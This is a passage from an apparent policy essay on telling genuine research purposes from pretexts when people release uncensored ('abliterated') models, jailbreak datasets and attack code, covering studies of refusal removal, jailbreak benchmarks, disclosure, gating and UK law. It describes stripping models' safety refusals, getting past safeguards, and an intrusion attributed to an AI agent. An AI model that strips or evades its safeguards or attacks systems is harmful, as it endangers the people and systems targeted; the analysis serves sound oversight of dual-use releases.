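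Lin and colleagues found 229 applications on GitHub that used models from the list. They judged most of them benign and 14 (6%) malicious. All 14 were for "not safe for work" role-play or storytelling, including a program that imitates Hitler and produces hate speech. The researchers counted all of this as cybercrime, although erotic role-play between adults is often legal. 10a Labs classed 25% of its larger GitHub sample as malicious. The difference shows how much these percentages depend on definitions, so a judge should check what the researchers counted as malicious.

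Finally, the researchers examined 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for the criminal chatbots on sale.

These figures don't measure what share of uncensored-model use is criminal. Lin and colleagues searched sites that advertise a lack of restrictions and forums where people sell malicious tools, so they were likely to find misuse. They would have missed both a fraudster working alone on a private computer and a laboratory testing a filter. The small number of forum listings doesn't mean that crime is rare either, because criminals have little reason to advertise a model that anyone can download for free. Estimating the share would require a random sample of downloaders and honest answers about what they did, but Hugging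 Face's public records don't identify the downloaders.

Makers' descriptions of their models give a rough idea of the intended market. Of the models Lin and colleagues found, 3,446 have descriptions that mention erotic or similar role-play, and 413 have descriptions that mention offensive cybersecurity. The researchers sorted the descriptions into ten types of "malicious" function, with no category for safety research, so their figures can't show how often makers claim a research purpose.

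### What the July 2026 intrusion supports

The best-known argument that defenders need models without refusals comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when commercial safeguards blocked the forensic work. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff had to submit large amounts of real attack code to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions, and the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

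The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left the company. They advise other defenders to choose and check a capable model before an emergency and have it ready to run on their own computers.

The episode supports publishing capable open-weight models, and it gives commercial providers a reason to find a way to recognise defenders. It doesn't show that anyone needs an uncensored model. GLM-5.2 was an ordinary release that still had its developer's safety training, and it was enough in the best-documented emergency. If anything, this weakens the case for uploading a stripped copy "for defenders". A different ordinary model might have refused, and a defender who recorded such a refusal would have much better evidence for needing a stripped copy.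 Hugging Face itself wrote that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Critics of uncensored models can't cite the episode as evidence either. Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used when it published its account, and later accounts attribute the attack to an agent from OpenAI, not to a downloaded model with its safeguards removed.

### Studies that needed an uncensored model

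A better example of research need comes from software security. Automatic detectors of flaws in code have to learn from correctly labeled examples, but between 20% and 71% of the labels in existing collections are wrong. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a language model could make better examples by adding one specified flaw to a safe program. The label would then be known in advance, and a checker would only have to confirm that the flaw was there.

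Because of its safety training, the largest of the three models the researchers tested, with 14 billion parameters, refused every request. After they removed its refusals, it produced a confirmed flaw in 88% of attempts on one set of programs and 97% on another. At least for this model, they could not have done the experiment with the version its developer published.

The need was narrower than that result suggests. The middle-sized model, with 7 billion parameters, refused 73% of the requests about longer programs but only 5% of those about short ones. Unaltered, it succeeded 94% of the time on the short programs. The smallest model rarely refused, and removing its refusals did not help because it often could not make the change. In early tests, Carleo and colleagues also tried code models from another family, which never refused. Someone who only wanted the training examples could perhaps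 have used one of those. But the researchers also wanted to distinguish refusal from inability, which required comparing versions of the same model with and without refusals.

Their study was a small feasibility test with 70 programs. They did not build a full training set or show that a detector learned more from it, so the defensive benefit is still unproven. They also made their own altered models instead of downloading finished ones. They published their evaluation code and results but withheld the altered models, which they plan to give only to applicants who have an institutional affiliation and state a research purpose. Their work is therefore evidence that researchers sometimes need an uncensored model, but not that they need it to be openly available for download.

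Studies of uncensored models as a phenomenon also need access to them. Sokhansanj ran 20 and Lin and colleagues ran dozens, mostly models uploaded by other people. This is real research use, and it helps moderators. But it is a circular justification for uploading more such models, because much of the need would disappear if the uploads did.

Other security research seems to manage without uncensored models. Only three of the 54 papers on attack programs that Happe and Cito audited chose models with reduced safeguards. These programs carry out the sort of task that models tend to refuse, so if uncensored models were essential to security research, more of the papers would probably have used them.

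Weidmann's figures of 3,500 models and 13 million downloads suggest that many people want models that don't refuse, although many of the downloads may be automated. The figures do not show how much of the demand comes from research, and the newspaper's report mentions no research project behind them. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that removing the safeguards "turns a model into an answering machine", which is a fair description of a general-purpose product. People want such a product for many reasons, and NPR mentions several accounts on X whose owners said they had used abliterated models to make pornography.

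Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of Alice, told NPR that models without refusals have legitimate uses in cybersecurity research and in catching criminals. According to heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026), the start-up Abliteration AI makes money from such models, which help security teams but also create new risks of misuse. A seller like this could provide better evidence than a download count, because it could ask its customers who they are and what they are working on.

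A judge can reasonably accept that some research demand exists, but only a handful of cases of research use are documented, compared with tens of millions of downloads. Even if a thousand research groups had each downloaded uncensored models a hundred times, they would account for only about 0.2% of the downloads Sokhansanj counted. Nobody knows the true share, and a releaser who cites total downloads as evidence of research demand has not shown that the share is higher.

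### Whether others build on released work

Releasers often promise more generally that other researchers will build on whatever they publish. In *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) used an automatic tool to find links to code and data in close to 9,000 papers from the four leading security conferences since 2000. Sharing has risen steadily, though new conference policies have not consistently increased it. These figures don't show whether anyone else runs the published code.

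Ballon's *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* describes how Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson tried to run 97 pieces of research code from two security conferences. Independent evaluators had already used each one to reproduce the published results, so these were among the best-prepared artifacts in the field. The three researchers generally limited themselves to an hour on each, used web searches and AI tools when they got stuck, and did not contact the code's authors.

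Of the 97, only 85 were still available and complete, and 23 of those needed special hardware or software. The researchers got 43 running within the hour, or 44% of the original sample. They rated only 23 easy to reuse, meaning less than ten minutes of active work. Three had stopped working within four months of the official evaluation.

The one-hour limit is strict, since a doctoral student who really needed a program would spend days on it. The study also measured only whether people could reuse the code, not whether anyone had wanted to. On that question, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue in *Living Artifacts* that a decade of artifact evaluation has made artifacts better and more widely available, but has not yet increased reuse or led research teams to build on each other's work. They want researchers to keep code running on shared public infrastructure and let others publish new versions.

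"Others will build on this" is therefore a weak argument for releasing attack code unless the author can say who they are. Most of the code in these studies is not especially hazardous, so little is lost when nobody reuses it, but releasing attack code adds risk even if no researcher ever uses it. Code that is hard to install keeps out some unskilled misusers, but a skilled criminal can repair it as well as a researcher can. The results apply less to uncensored models, which are easy for anyone to reuse because they usually come in standard formats that run with common software.

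### Auditing one artifact

A judge can test the promise for a particular artifact by checking what later authors did with it. Citation counts alone won't do, because people cite a paper for many reasons, often just to acknowledge that it exists. A small audit takes a day or two:

1. Identify the exact file and version, and list the works that cite it. Search for the file's name as well, since some authors use a file without citing its paper. Leave out works by the releaser.
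2. Draw a random sample of about 50. Choosing the most famous works instead could make the artifact look more useful than it is.
3. Read how the authors of each work did their research, and decide whether they only mention the artifact, ran it, or needed it. They needed it if a description, an ordinary model or an existing equivalent would not have answered their question.
4. Ask a second person to sort the same works independently, and discuss any disagreements. The line between running and needing an artifact is where people are most likely to differ.
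5. Report all three counts, with the margin of error.

Suppose 400 works cite a jailbreak collection. In a sample of 50 works, 38 only mention the collection, nine used it without needing it, and three needed it. Three out of 50 is 6%, which suggests that about 24 of the 400 needed it, though with such a small sample the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 65. That estimate is still far more informative than the citation count. If none of the 50 had needed the collection, the true share could still be as high as about 6%, so a judge should read more of the works before concluding that none did.

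The audit works badly for a new artifact, because papers that use it may take a year or more to appear. It also misses companies that test their products with the artifact without publishing the results. A releaser who believes such companies are the main users can ask a few of them for a letter describing how they used it. The audit provides no information about misuse, because criminals don't write papers, so a good result still has to be weighed against the added risk.

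Whether a paper counts as evidence of research use depends on which artifact the judge is auditing. Lin and colleagues and Carleo and colleagues both cite the 2024 refusal paper by Arditi and colleagues, who released code with it. In an audit of that code, Lin and colleagues' paper would count only as a mention, because it describes the method without using it. Carleo and colleagues used the method with other developers' software, so they needed the published finding but not the released code. An audit of the abliterated models on Hugging Face would give different results, because Lin and colleagues needed some of those uploads for their tests, while Carleo and colleagues made their own models.

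## Telling a real research purpose from a pretext

The phrase "for research purposes only" is almost no evidence of a real research purpose, because a fraudster looking for customers can type it as easily as a doctoral student testing a fraud filter. A sign of sincerity is useful only if honest releasers show it more often than people using research as a pretext. Usually that happens because showing the sign is more of a burden for the pretenders, which economists call costly signalling.

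Suppose someone finds a new jailbreak for a company's chatbot, tells the company, and waits three months before publishing. The delay is a nuisance for a researcher, but the result is still worth publishing afterwards. If the person wants other people to use the jailbreak, it may no longer work by then, because the company has had three months to block it.

### How much a sign is worth

A sign's likelihood ratio is the share of honest releasers who show it divided by the share of pretenders who show it. A judge can use the ratio to update an estimate:

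*new odds that the purpose is real = old odds × likelihood ratio*

Suppose a moderator thinks 20% of uploads like the one under review have a real research purpose, or odds of 1 to 4. Honest releasers and pretenders all write the disclaimer, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If 60% of honest releasers but only 15% of pretenders tell the affected vendor before publishing, disclosure has a ratio of 4. If 60% of honest releasers and 20% of pretenders publish an evaluation that fits their stated question, the evaluation has a ratio of 3.

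| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance that the purpose is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| "For research purposes only" | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Disclosure to the vendor | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| An evaluation that fits the question | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because nobody has a sample of people who have admitted to pretending. The calculation is still useful for comparing signs and for working out how much a missing sign should lower the estimate. With these numbers, 40% of honest releasers and 85% of pretenders don't tell the vendor. Not telling the vendor therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.47, which lowers the moderator's estimate that the releaser is honest from 20% to about 11%.

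The last step in the table is correct only if the two signs are independent, and often they aren't. Releasers usually have to measure a weakness before reporting it to a vendor, so many who disclose will have an evaluation anyway. Suppose that among releasers who told the vendor, 90% of the honest ones and 60% of the pretenders also publish a fitting evaluation. The ratio for the evaluation is then only 1.5, and the estimate rises from 50% to 60% rather than 75%. Similarly, an ethics section, a licence and a contact address that all come from one template should count as one sign.

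The starting estimate matters too. A conference reviewer might reasonably start out 90% confident that the research purpose is real, because few people write a whole paper as cover for releasing a file. Both signs together would raise that to about 99%, which would hardly affect the decision, so the reviewer's time is better spent on whether the release is justified. Pretexts are mainly a problem for hubs, where uploading takes minutes and the uploader may be a stranger.

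### The question and the file

One good sign of a real research purpose is a dated record of the research question from before the release, such as a grant application, a thesis plan or a public registration of the study. Such a record makes it less likely that the releaser decided to publish and then looked for a reason, a habit USENIX warns authors about.

The lack of a research question recorded in advance proves little. Much honest research begins with trying things out, and ethics boards, which would keep a dated record, mostly review research on people. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), which altered a range of open-weight models, needed no board review because it involved no human participants or personal data. Happe and Cito found ethics review relevant to only ten of the 54 papers on attack programs they examined, and none of the ten documented a full review. Someone using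 research as a pretext can also record a question in advance if it is vague enough. "How do people use models that never refuse?" fits almost any upload. The judge can ask the releaser which result would have surprised them and how the study could have produced it.

A match between the released file and the research question is harder to fake, because the judge can open the file. Suppose a releaser says that a jailbreak collection will show whether refusal training works as well in Welsh as in English. The researchers would need the same requests in both languages, including the failed attempts, to calculate success rates. An attacker has no use for the failures. If the collection contains only the prompts that worked, sorted by how harmful the answers were, its maker probably designed it for people who want to use the jailbreaks, not for comparing the two languages.

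*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compares recent open-weight models with their predecessors, so altering both generations fits the question in its title. The researchers justify publishing most of the altered models by pointing out, in the ethics statement, that other people had already released altered versions of nine of the original models. That is relevant to how much risk the release adds, but it doesn't show that anyone needs the new copies for research. The researchers also concede that they did not test how often the existing altered versions of four of those models still refuse requests. This concession is a modest sign of sincerity, because someone using research as a pretext has little reason to volunteer a weakness in the case for release.

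An artifact can suit a research purpose by accident. GPT-4chan suits research on hate-speech detectors, although its maker described it as a prank. A good fit is therefore better evidence that a release is useful than that the releaser is honest. Anyone assessing the justification should check whether the releaser mentioned the research use before somebody else suggested it.

### Names, descriptions and measurements

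A title or advertisement can count heavily against a research claim. If the page promises "no limits" and shows a fake bank email as its sample output, the uploader is advertising the file for misuse. Such wording also affects who finds the file. One account, which made 11% of the compressed copies 10a Labs counted, chose models by searching their descriptions for words associated with uncensoring.

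A neutral title is only weak evidence in the releaser's favour, since titles are easy to change. It is an even worse guide to what users will do. The nonprofit AI Forensics tested this for the report *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) by posting a tool labelled "image editing" on Hugging Face Spaces, where visitors can run models in their browser. The tool had no tag for adult use, and it recorded requests without producing any images. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, it received 1,081 submissions within a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

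The test also shows that a tool's page may not reveal its purpose. AI Forensics had a real research purpose but could not announce it, because users who knew about the study would have behaved differently. A moderator who saw only the page would have found an ordinary image tool and no mention of research. Its design would have distinguished it from a harmful tool, because it never generated an image.

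Some people who release hazardous artifacts don't claim a research purpose, so there is no pretext to look for. Weidmann, for example, defended the refusal-stripping program to NPR on openly political grounds.

Good documentation helps researchers repeat an experiment, so honest releasers have a reason to write it. But Lin and colleagues found that many uploaders of every kind don't, so a thin description is weak evidence of a pretext. A polished description is also weak evidence of a research purpose, because a language model can now write one in a minute.

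Measurements are more useful, provided they include results unfavorable to the releaser. 10a Labs recounts that Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored model and reported that it refuses only 2.2% of requests. A researcher might want that figure, but so would a customer choosing a product. A research evaluation would usually also report the abilities the model lost, the requests it still failed on and the margin of error.

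A discussion of possible misuse is a poor substitute for measurements or action. Happe and Cito compared the 31 papers that acknowledged dual use with the 23 that didn't. The first group was much more likely to offer at least generic advice to defenders (52% against 9%). But only seven of the 31 (23%) reported concrete countermeasures, compared with one of the 23 (4%), and that difference could be chance.

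### Dealings with vendors and users

Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected developer about a weakness, and allowing time to fix it, before publishing. It had the highest ratio in the worked example because the developer might fix a weakness that a pretender wanted to exploit. A pretender loses nothing by sending a message the evening before publication, which leaves too little time for a fix. A judge can ask for the correspondence and check how long the developer had.

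Honest researchers disclose jailbreaks less often than the example assumes. Nine of the papers Happe and Cito audited describe getting past a model's safeguards, and none mentions reporting this to the model's provider. Some of the researchers may have reported it without saying so in the paper. The sample is also small, and even if a quarter of such papers normally mentioned a report, there would be about a 1 in 13 chance that none of the nine did. Still, many researchers in this field seem to treat bypassing a safeguard as a routine step rather than a finding. Until that changes, a judge should give real credit for disclosure but hold its absence only slightly against a researcher.

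Sometimes there is nothing to disclose. Only one of the 54 papers reported a new vulnerability of the ordinary kind, and its authors told the vendor. With an uncensored model, telling the original developer would protect almost nobody, because people already have copies. In such cases the judge should ignore disclosure as a sign rather than count it as missing.

Precautions against misuse by outsiders are evidence of a real research purpose when they make the release less useful to misusers. A fraudster gains nothing from publishing a scam dataset with the working scams removed. A licence that forbids harmful use is weaker evidence, because adding one takes almost as little effort as adding a disclaimer. It gives the releaser grounds for complaint, but Lin and colleagues found that at least 25.5% of the open-weight models behind the uncensored applications they studied were running in breach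 of their licences. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* adds such restrictions to most of the models it releases. It also keeps the harmful answers private and withholds five altered models, and these precautions are better evidence because they reduce what a misuser can get.

A judge should also check whether a precaution prevents deliberate misuse or only accidents. Some attack programs require a person to approve each action. Happe and colleagues point out that this prevents accidents by well-meaning users but doesn't stop a criminal, who can approve the attack.

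An accountable contact is someone who can answer questions about the file and has something to lose by lying. Someone with a university address is one example, and so is someone who has done useful security work under the same pseudonym for ten years. These credentials aren't conclusive, because people can borrow a supervisor's name or buy an old account. Most uploaders of uncensored models also have little record to check, at least under the name they use. 10a Labs found that 61% of the producers it identified had published only one such model.

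A releaser's response to reports of abuse can be strong evidence of their purpose, because by then they have something to lose. Suppose a user asks in a public discussion how to make an attack program work against a named hospital. If the maintainer explains how, the research claim becomes very doubtful, regardless of the purpose stated on the project page. If the maintainer refuses, reports the user and removes the feature despite losing some popularity, that suggests good faith. However, this evidence arrives only after people have downloaded the file. A slow reply may mean only that one volunteer maintains the project at weekends, and a quick removal may be for show if the same file reappears under another name.

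### Income from the release

Almost all research is funded by someone, so payment alone is weak evidence of a pretext. It is more useful to check whether the releaser earns more when more people use the file, including people who misuse it. A grant pays the same amount however many people download the dataset, but someone who sells subscriptions earns more with each customer and so has a reason not to ask what customers are doing.

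Muah.AI, the erotic chat service that Lin and colleagues linked to two uncensored models, charged many of its more than 14,000 active users $19.99 a month. If all 14,000 had paid, the service would have brought in about $280,000 a month. An operator with that income would need very good evidence to support a claim that the models behind the service were a safety experiment. The income would not be evidence against whoever made the original models unless they received some of it.

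Venice.ai is a more difficult case because it paid the creator of a popular family of uncensored models to develop its model. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use the company's service or that model, including chatbots, coding assistants, cybersecurity tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. A company can have customers who do research without having a research purpose of its own. If Venice.ai claimed a research purpose, a judge could ask how many customers had described a research project and whether those customers were offered a different price or conditions.

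People who release an artifact without being paid can still have strong motives other than research, such as attention, status in a community or the pleasure of annoying a large company. The absence of income is therefore weak evidence of a research purpose.

### Two official lists

GitHub prohibits synthetic media and AI tool projects that are for creating, or encourage people to create, sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. To decide whether a project breaks this rule, GitHub's moderators use a short published list of factors: how the project works, how its makers market it, its documentation and external links, and the kind of support its maintainers give. They may also consider any other relevant fact.

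The policy covers only those three uses, so it doesn't settle how to treat a program that attacks networks, and GitHub generally presumes good intent behind security research. But the factors apply just as well to other artifacts. Links are also a useful sign. If a project's page has a careful research statement but links to a chat group where members trade stolen passwords, the link is better evidence of the project's purpose than the statement.

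English law has a longer list. Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply an "article" with the intention that someone will use it for computer misuse, such as breaking into a system. It is a separate offence to supply an article in the belief that someone is likely to use it in that way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which decides whether to bring most criminal cases in England and Wales, explains in the CPS's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance how prosecutors should treat tools that have both lawful and criminal uses. They should ask:

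- whether someone developed the article primarily, deliberately and solely to commit a computer misuse offence;
- whether it is available commercially on a wide scale, through legitimate channels;
- whether people widely use it for legitimate purposes;
- whether it has a substantial installed base;
- how the context of the offence compares with the article's original purpose.

Prosecutors should also consider what thought, if any, the suspect gave to who would use the article. The CPS contrasts circulating it to "a closed and vetted list of IT security professionals" with posting it openly. Suspecting that someone might misuse it is not enough for the offence based on belief. If the evidence is sufficient, prosecutors then decide whether a prosecution is in the public interest, based on factors including the damage to the victim, whether financial gain was the main purpose, and whether the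 suspect used sophisticated means to hide or disguise an identity.

| Sign | GitHub | CPS |
|---|---|---|
| Question recorded before release | Not listed | Not listed, though the original purpose counts |
| Fit between file and question | How the project is configured | What the article does, and whether crime was its sole purpose |
| Name and advertising | Marketing and external links | Whether sellers use legitimate channels |
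| Documentation and measurements | README and other documentation | Not listed |
| Coordinated disclosure | Not listed | Not listed |
| Steps against outside misuse | Partly, through configuration | Closed and vetted list, or open posting |
| Accountable contact | Not listed | Concealed or disguised identity |
| Response to abuse reports | Support from the maintainers | Not listed |
| Income | Not listed | Financial gain as the main purpose |

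Neither list mentions coordinated disclosure, probably because both cover much more than research. GitHub's list focuses on what a moderator can see on a project's page, while prosecutors can also obtain messages and bank records. A hub that used the prosecutors' list would have to drop much of it or ask the uploader for the missing information.

The CPS's questions about popularity also suit commercial products better than research. Even an honest doctoral student's prototype has no users on the day of its release, unlike a well-known network scanner with thousands of lawful users. The CPS's questions about design and audience are more useful for a new research file.

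As section 3A is worded, a good motive is no defence for someone who supplies a tool believing that it is likely to be used to commit an offence. A researcher who writes that criminals will probably adopt a program, and then posts it openly without any precautions, has left a record of that belief. This doesn't mean that a prosecutor would bring a case, or that researchers should stop writing about misuse, but those who forecast misuse ought to explain in the same place what they did about it.

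Critics think the factors leave too much to discretion. The CyberUp Campaign, a British group that wants to reform the Act, criticized an earlier revision of the guidance in *Updated prosecutorial guidance 'does not provide certainty'*. The US Justice Department goes further and tells federal prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows good-faith security research. This policy still has gaps, according to *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors*, because state prosecutors can bring charges and companies can sue. Uncertainty is a serious fault in a criminal law, but it matters less to a hub moderator, who can ask an uploader for more information and reverse a mistake the next day.

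### Objections to judging purpose

Some people think motive is irrelevant because only consequences matter, and a scam script does the same damage whether a scientist or a swindler uploads it. They are partly right, which is why the decision should depend on whether the justification is sufficient. Moral traditions also disagree about which releases are acceptable, and a judge who had to settle that disagreement first could never review a file.

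But consequences often depend on what the releaser does next, and motive helps predict that. Suppose open release of a dataset would lead to 100 cases of misuse, and honest vetting of applicants would prevent 80 of them. The releaser promises to vet everyone. Assume a sincere releaser would keep the promise and a pretender would not. If there is a 75% chance that the purpose is real, the judge should expect 40 cases of misuse. If the chance is 20%, the judge should expect 84. If the judge can read the whole file and the releaser will have no further role, nothing depends on the releaser's word, so the objection succeeds and the judge can ignore motive.

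Another objection is that tests of sincerity turn into tests of status, which shut out independent and anonymous researchers. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* shows how this can happen. It describes a legal defence, proposed as of May 2026, for researchers who scan internet-connected systems. The defence would cover only British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people hold that accreditation, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 in the sector. Critics called the plan "pay to play", and Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, argued that rules based on professional roles or certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The government reportedly worries that a broad defence would give malicious actors legal cover.

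A missing credential is poor evidence of a pretext. If 0.4% of honest researchers are accredited and no pretenders are, then 99.6% of honest researchers and all pretenders lack accreditation. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.996, so a judge who treats the lack of accreditation as suspicious is making an arithmetical mistake. Holding the credential would be strong evidence of an honest purpose, but almost nobody has one.

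Most of the other signs don't require a credential. An anonymous researcher can record a question, include failed attempts, tell a vendor and answer abuse reports. Anonymity does weaken a promise about future conduct, because nobody can hold an unknown person to it. Someone with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employer who forbids outside work, could ask a trusted colleague or organisation to confirm the project privately. If nobody will, the judge can still approve a release whose safety doesn't depend on the promise.

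The most practical objection is that pretenders learn what to imitate by reading published criteria. Happe and Cito expect a similar problem with the new conference rules, since authors can satisfy most of them by listing the people affected and describing possible harms. In the worked example, 20% of pretenders published a fitting evaluation. If that rose to 50% because everybody had read the criteria, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.2, and the evaluation would raise the moderator's estimate from 50% to only about 55%.

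Keeping the criteria secret would be worse than publishing them, because honest releasers wouldn't know what to provide and couldn't tell whether a rejection was fair. Pretenders would eventually work out the criteria anyway by uploading variations and seeing which ones weren't removed. A hub can publish its criteria and still vary its checks, for example by asking about a randomly chosen part of the dataset or requesting the raw results behind one figure.

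Signs of a real research purpose are also more useful if they do some good even when a pretender copies them. A pretender who gives a vendor three months to fix a jailbreak has still helped the vendor's users, and one who removes the working scams from a dataset has published a safer dataset, whereas a fake ethics statement protects nobody. Happe and Cito suggest asking authors which concrete steps prevent harm and how much harm remains, instead of asking who might suffer. A pretender can lie here too, but the judge can check whether the steps exist.

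## Choosing the least hazardous release that serves the purpose

Someone with sincere motives and a good research question can still release more than the question needs. The necessity test is meant to identify such cases. If a less hazardous form of the artifact would answer the question nearly as well, the research claim doesn't justify releasing the more hazardous one.

The test compares two forms of release at a time. For open release and gated access, the comparison is:

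*open release is justified over gated access only if extra research benefit > extra harm*

"Extra" means the difference between the two forms. Any benefit that gated access would bring anyway doesn't count in favour of open release.

Suppose a team has collected 10,000 requests for help with fraud, along with a model's replies. The team estimates how much fraud other engineers could prevent with the data and how much criminals would commit with it.

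| Form of release | Fraud prevented | Fraud added | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and labels only, open to all | $900,000 | $20,000 | $880,000 |
| Full dataset, gated | $1,000,000 | $60,000 | $940,000 |
| Full dataset, open to all | $1,050,000 | $400,000 | $650,000 |

The team should gate the full dataset. Gated access passes the test because, compared with publishing only the requests and labels, it adds $40,000 of fraud but includes the replies, which help engineers prevent another $100,000. Open release fails because, compared with gated access, it adds another $340,000 of fraud and prevents only another $50,000, even though the last row shows that it prevents far more fraud in total than it adds.

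Few releasers have figures like these, but most can say which projects open release would allow that gated access wouldn't. If a releaser can't name any, the extra benefit of open release is probably small. It may not be zero, since people sometimes find unforeseen uses for a public file, but the evidence on reuse gives little reason to expect many such uses for attack code.

If the estimates are close, the team should choose the narrower release, because it can open a gated dataset later but can't restrict copies that people have already downloaded. Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure decision about their jailbreak benchmark as irreversible for the same reason.

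### Eight forms of release

| Form | What researchers can still do | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate results | Learn how common a weakness is | Any way to repeat the tests |
| Redacted examples | See what the tests looked like | Enough material to run them |
| Requests without harmful answers | Try the same requests on other models | The means to check the original labels |
| Delayed release | Everything, after the delay | Time |
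| Sharing on request | Everything, if the releaser agrees | Independence from the releaser |
| Gated download | Everything, if they meet the condition | Colleagues who can't meet it |
| Hosted access | Send requests to a model on the releaser's computers | The chance to study or alter the model itself |
| Full release | Everything | Nothing at first, though a public test can lose its value |

The hazard increases only roughly from top to bottom. Hosted access is often safer than a gated download, because the model file never leaves the releaser's computers. Delayed release ends up as hazardous as full release if nobody can fix the weakness in the meantime.

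Releasers can also combine forms of release. MLCommons has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language for its ordinary safety benchmark. It publishes some as a practice set and keeps the official test set private.

A public test can lose its value because developers can train a model on the published prompts, which raises the model's score without making it safer. Maple and colleagues cite research that found most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately. JailbreakBench, another jailbreak benchmark, puts more weight on reproducibility and requires people who submit attacks to publish them. Both concerns are reasonable, but releasing a test set in full can benefit research less than a more limited release would.

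### Results without the attacks

MLCommons published mainly aggregate results for its jailbreak benchmark. It gave each of the eight models an overall grade and a figure for how much less safe the model became under attack, but it pooled the results for each type of harm and each category of attack across all eight. It also published its scoring rules and the error rates of its automated graders.

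The release omitted the prompts, the code, the names of the specific attacks and the graders' detailed settings. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the full records under controlled conditions. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attack code, which is a weaker check than a review by someone outside the consortium.

These restrictions make it hard to find out why three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the models are robust or that they didn't understand the disguised requests. An outsider with the prompts could check the answers for signs of confusion, but the public has only percentages.

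Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on the research question. A company choosing between models can use the grades, and someone who wants to know which broad kinds of attack work best can use the pooled figures. An engineer building a defence against one particular attack needs more than these and would have to apply for access.

MLCommons held back its figures for each model on each type of harm because it couldn't yet calculate margins of error that included the graders' mistakes. Child-safety experts advised that the figures on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them in a later version. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects to keep publishing only pooled results. A releaser can therefore release different parts of one artifact in different forms.

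### Leaving out the answers

Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) is a dataset of jailbreaks that people wrote as conversations of several messages. Its makers left out the models' answers and any export-controlled technical information, which the law restricts from leaving the country. Other researchers can still send the messages to a new model and count how often it complies.

But they can't check whether the original answers were as harmful as the makers judged. Leaving out the answers is also a bigger loss for a conversation than for a single prompt, because each message may respond to the previous answer. A reader can't always see why a tactic worked, and a new model may reply so differently that the next message no longer makes sense. Leaving out export-controlled content also makes the dataset less useful for testing some of the most dangerous subjects.

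Other datasets would be useless without the answers. *JailbreakQR* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a published dataset of 400 jailbreak prompts, each with a model's response. Experienced annotators labeled each attempt as failed, partially successful or successful, and gave their reasons. The dataset is for testing jailbreak evaluators, programs that decide whether a jailbreak has worked. An evaluator needs a response to judge, and testing it properly requires more than failed attempts. The harmful answers are therefore necessary, which makes it more important to control who gets them.

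### Delay and sharing on request

Delay is most useful when somebody can fix the weakness before publication. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) compared how well AI systems attack software with how well they repair it. Some of the study's five private test environments contained real flaws that the researchers had reported to the developers but nobody had fixed yet. Publishing exploits for those flaws before they were fixed would have given criminals a way to attack software in use.

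Heldt and colleagues withheld the target programs, the exploit instructions, the repairs and the raw records of the AI systems' actions. They even replaced the names of the types of flaw with labels such as "Group 1". They published anonymised scores and the analysis scripts, and invited other researchers to request controlled access to the rest.

Anyone can therefore recompute the tables, but repeating the tests requires the researchers' permission. Recomputing a table checks the arithmetic but not the scores. For example, the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which an AI defender had changed the code. A reader can count those wins but can't inspect the private tests that decided them.

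Those tests had errors, which led Heldt and colleagues to discard two results from an experiment with 50 planned runs. They also examined 41 checks on a single task and found that seven passed a version of the program that didn't work, although a separate check rejected it. They deserve credit for reporting these errors, but an outsider would need the private files to look for more.

Withholding unpatched exploits easily passes the necessity test. A judge should still ask what will end the delay, such as a fixed date or a patch, because otherwise a temporary restriction can become permanent. Heldt and colleagues are withholding their files "pending coordinated disclosure", but they also worry that future models could learn the solutions from published tasks. That second reason will remain after the developers fix the flaws.

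Delay is a poor safeguard for an uncensored model, because the model would be just as easy to misuse six months later. Waiting helps only if people use the time to prepare other defences.

Sharing on request works without a deadline, but it lets researchers decide who may check their work. They might refuse a critic, or change jobs and stop answering. An independent organisation could hold the files and approve requests instead. Maple and colleagues recommend secure evidence repositories and outside verification, which would also help settle disputes about who found something first.

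### How gates fail

A gated download gives approved applicants the whole file, so its safety depends on who gets approved and what they do with it. To download JailbreakQR, an applicant must accept a data use agreement and provide an institutional email address or an ORCID iD, a number that identifies a researcher. Applicants who have only one are told to type "PLACEHOLDER" in the field for the other. Chu and colleagues say they reject people who provide neither and don't let them apply again.

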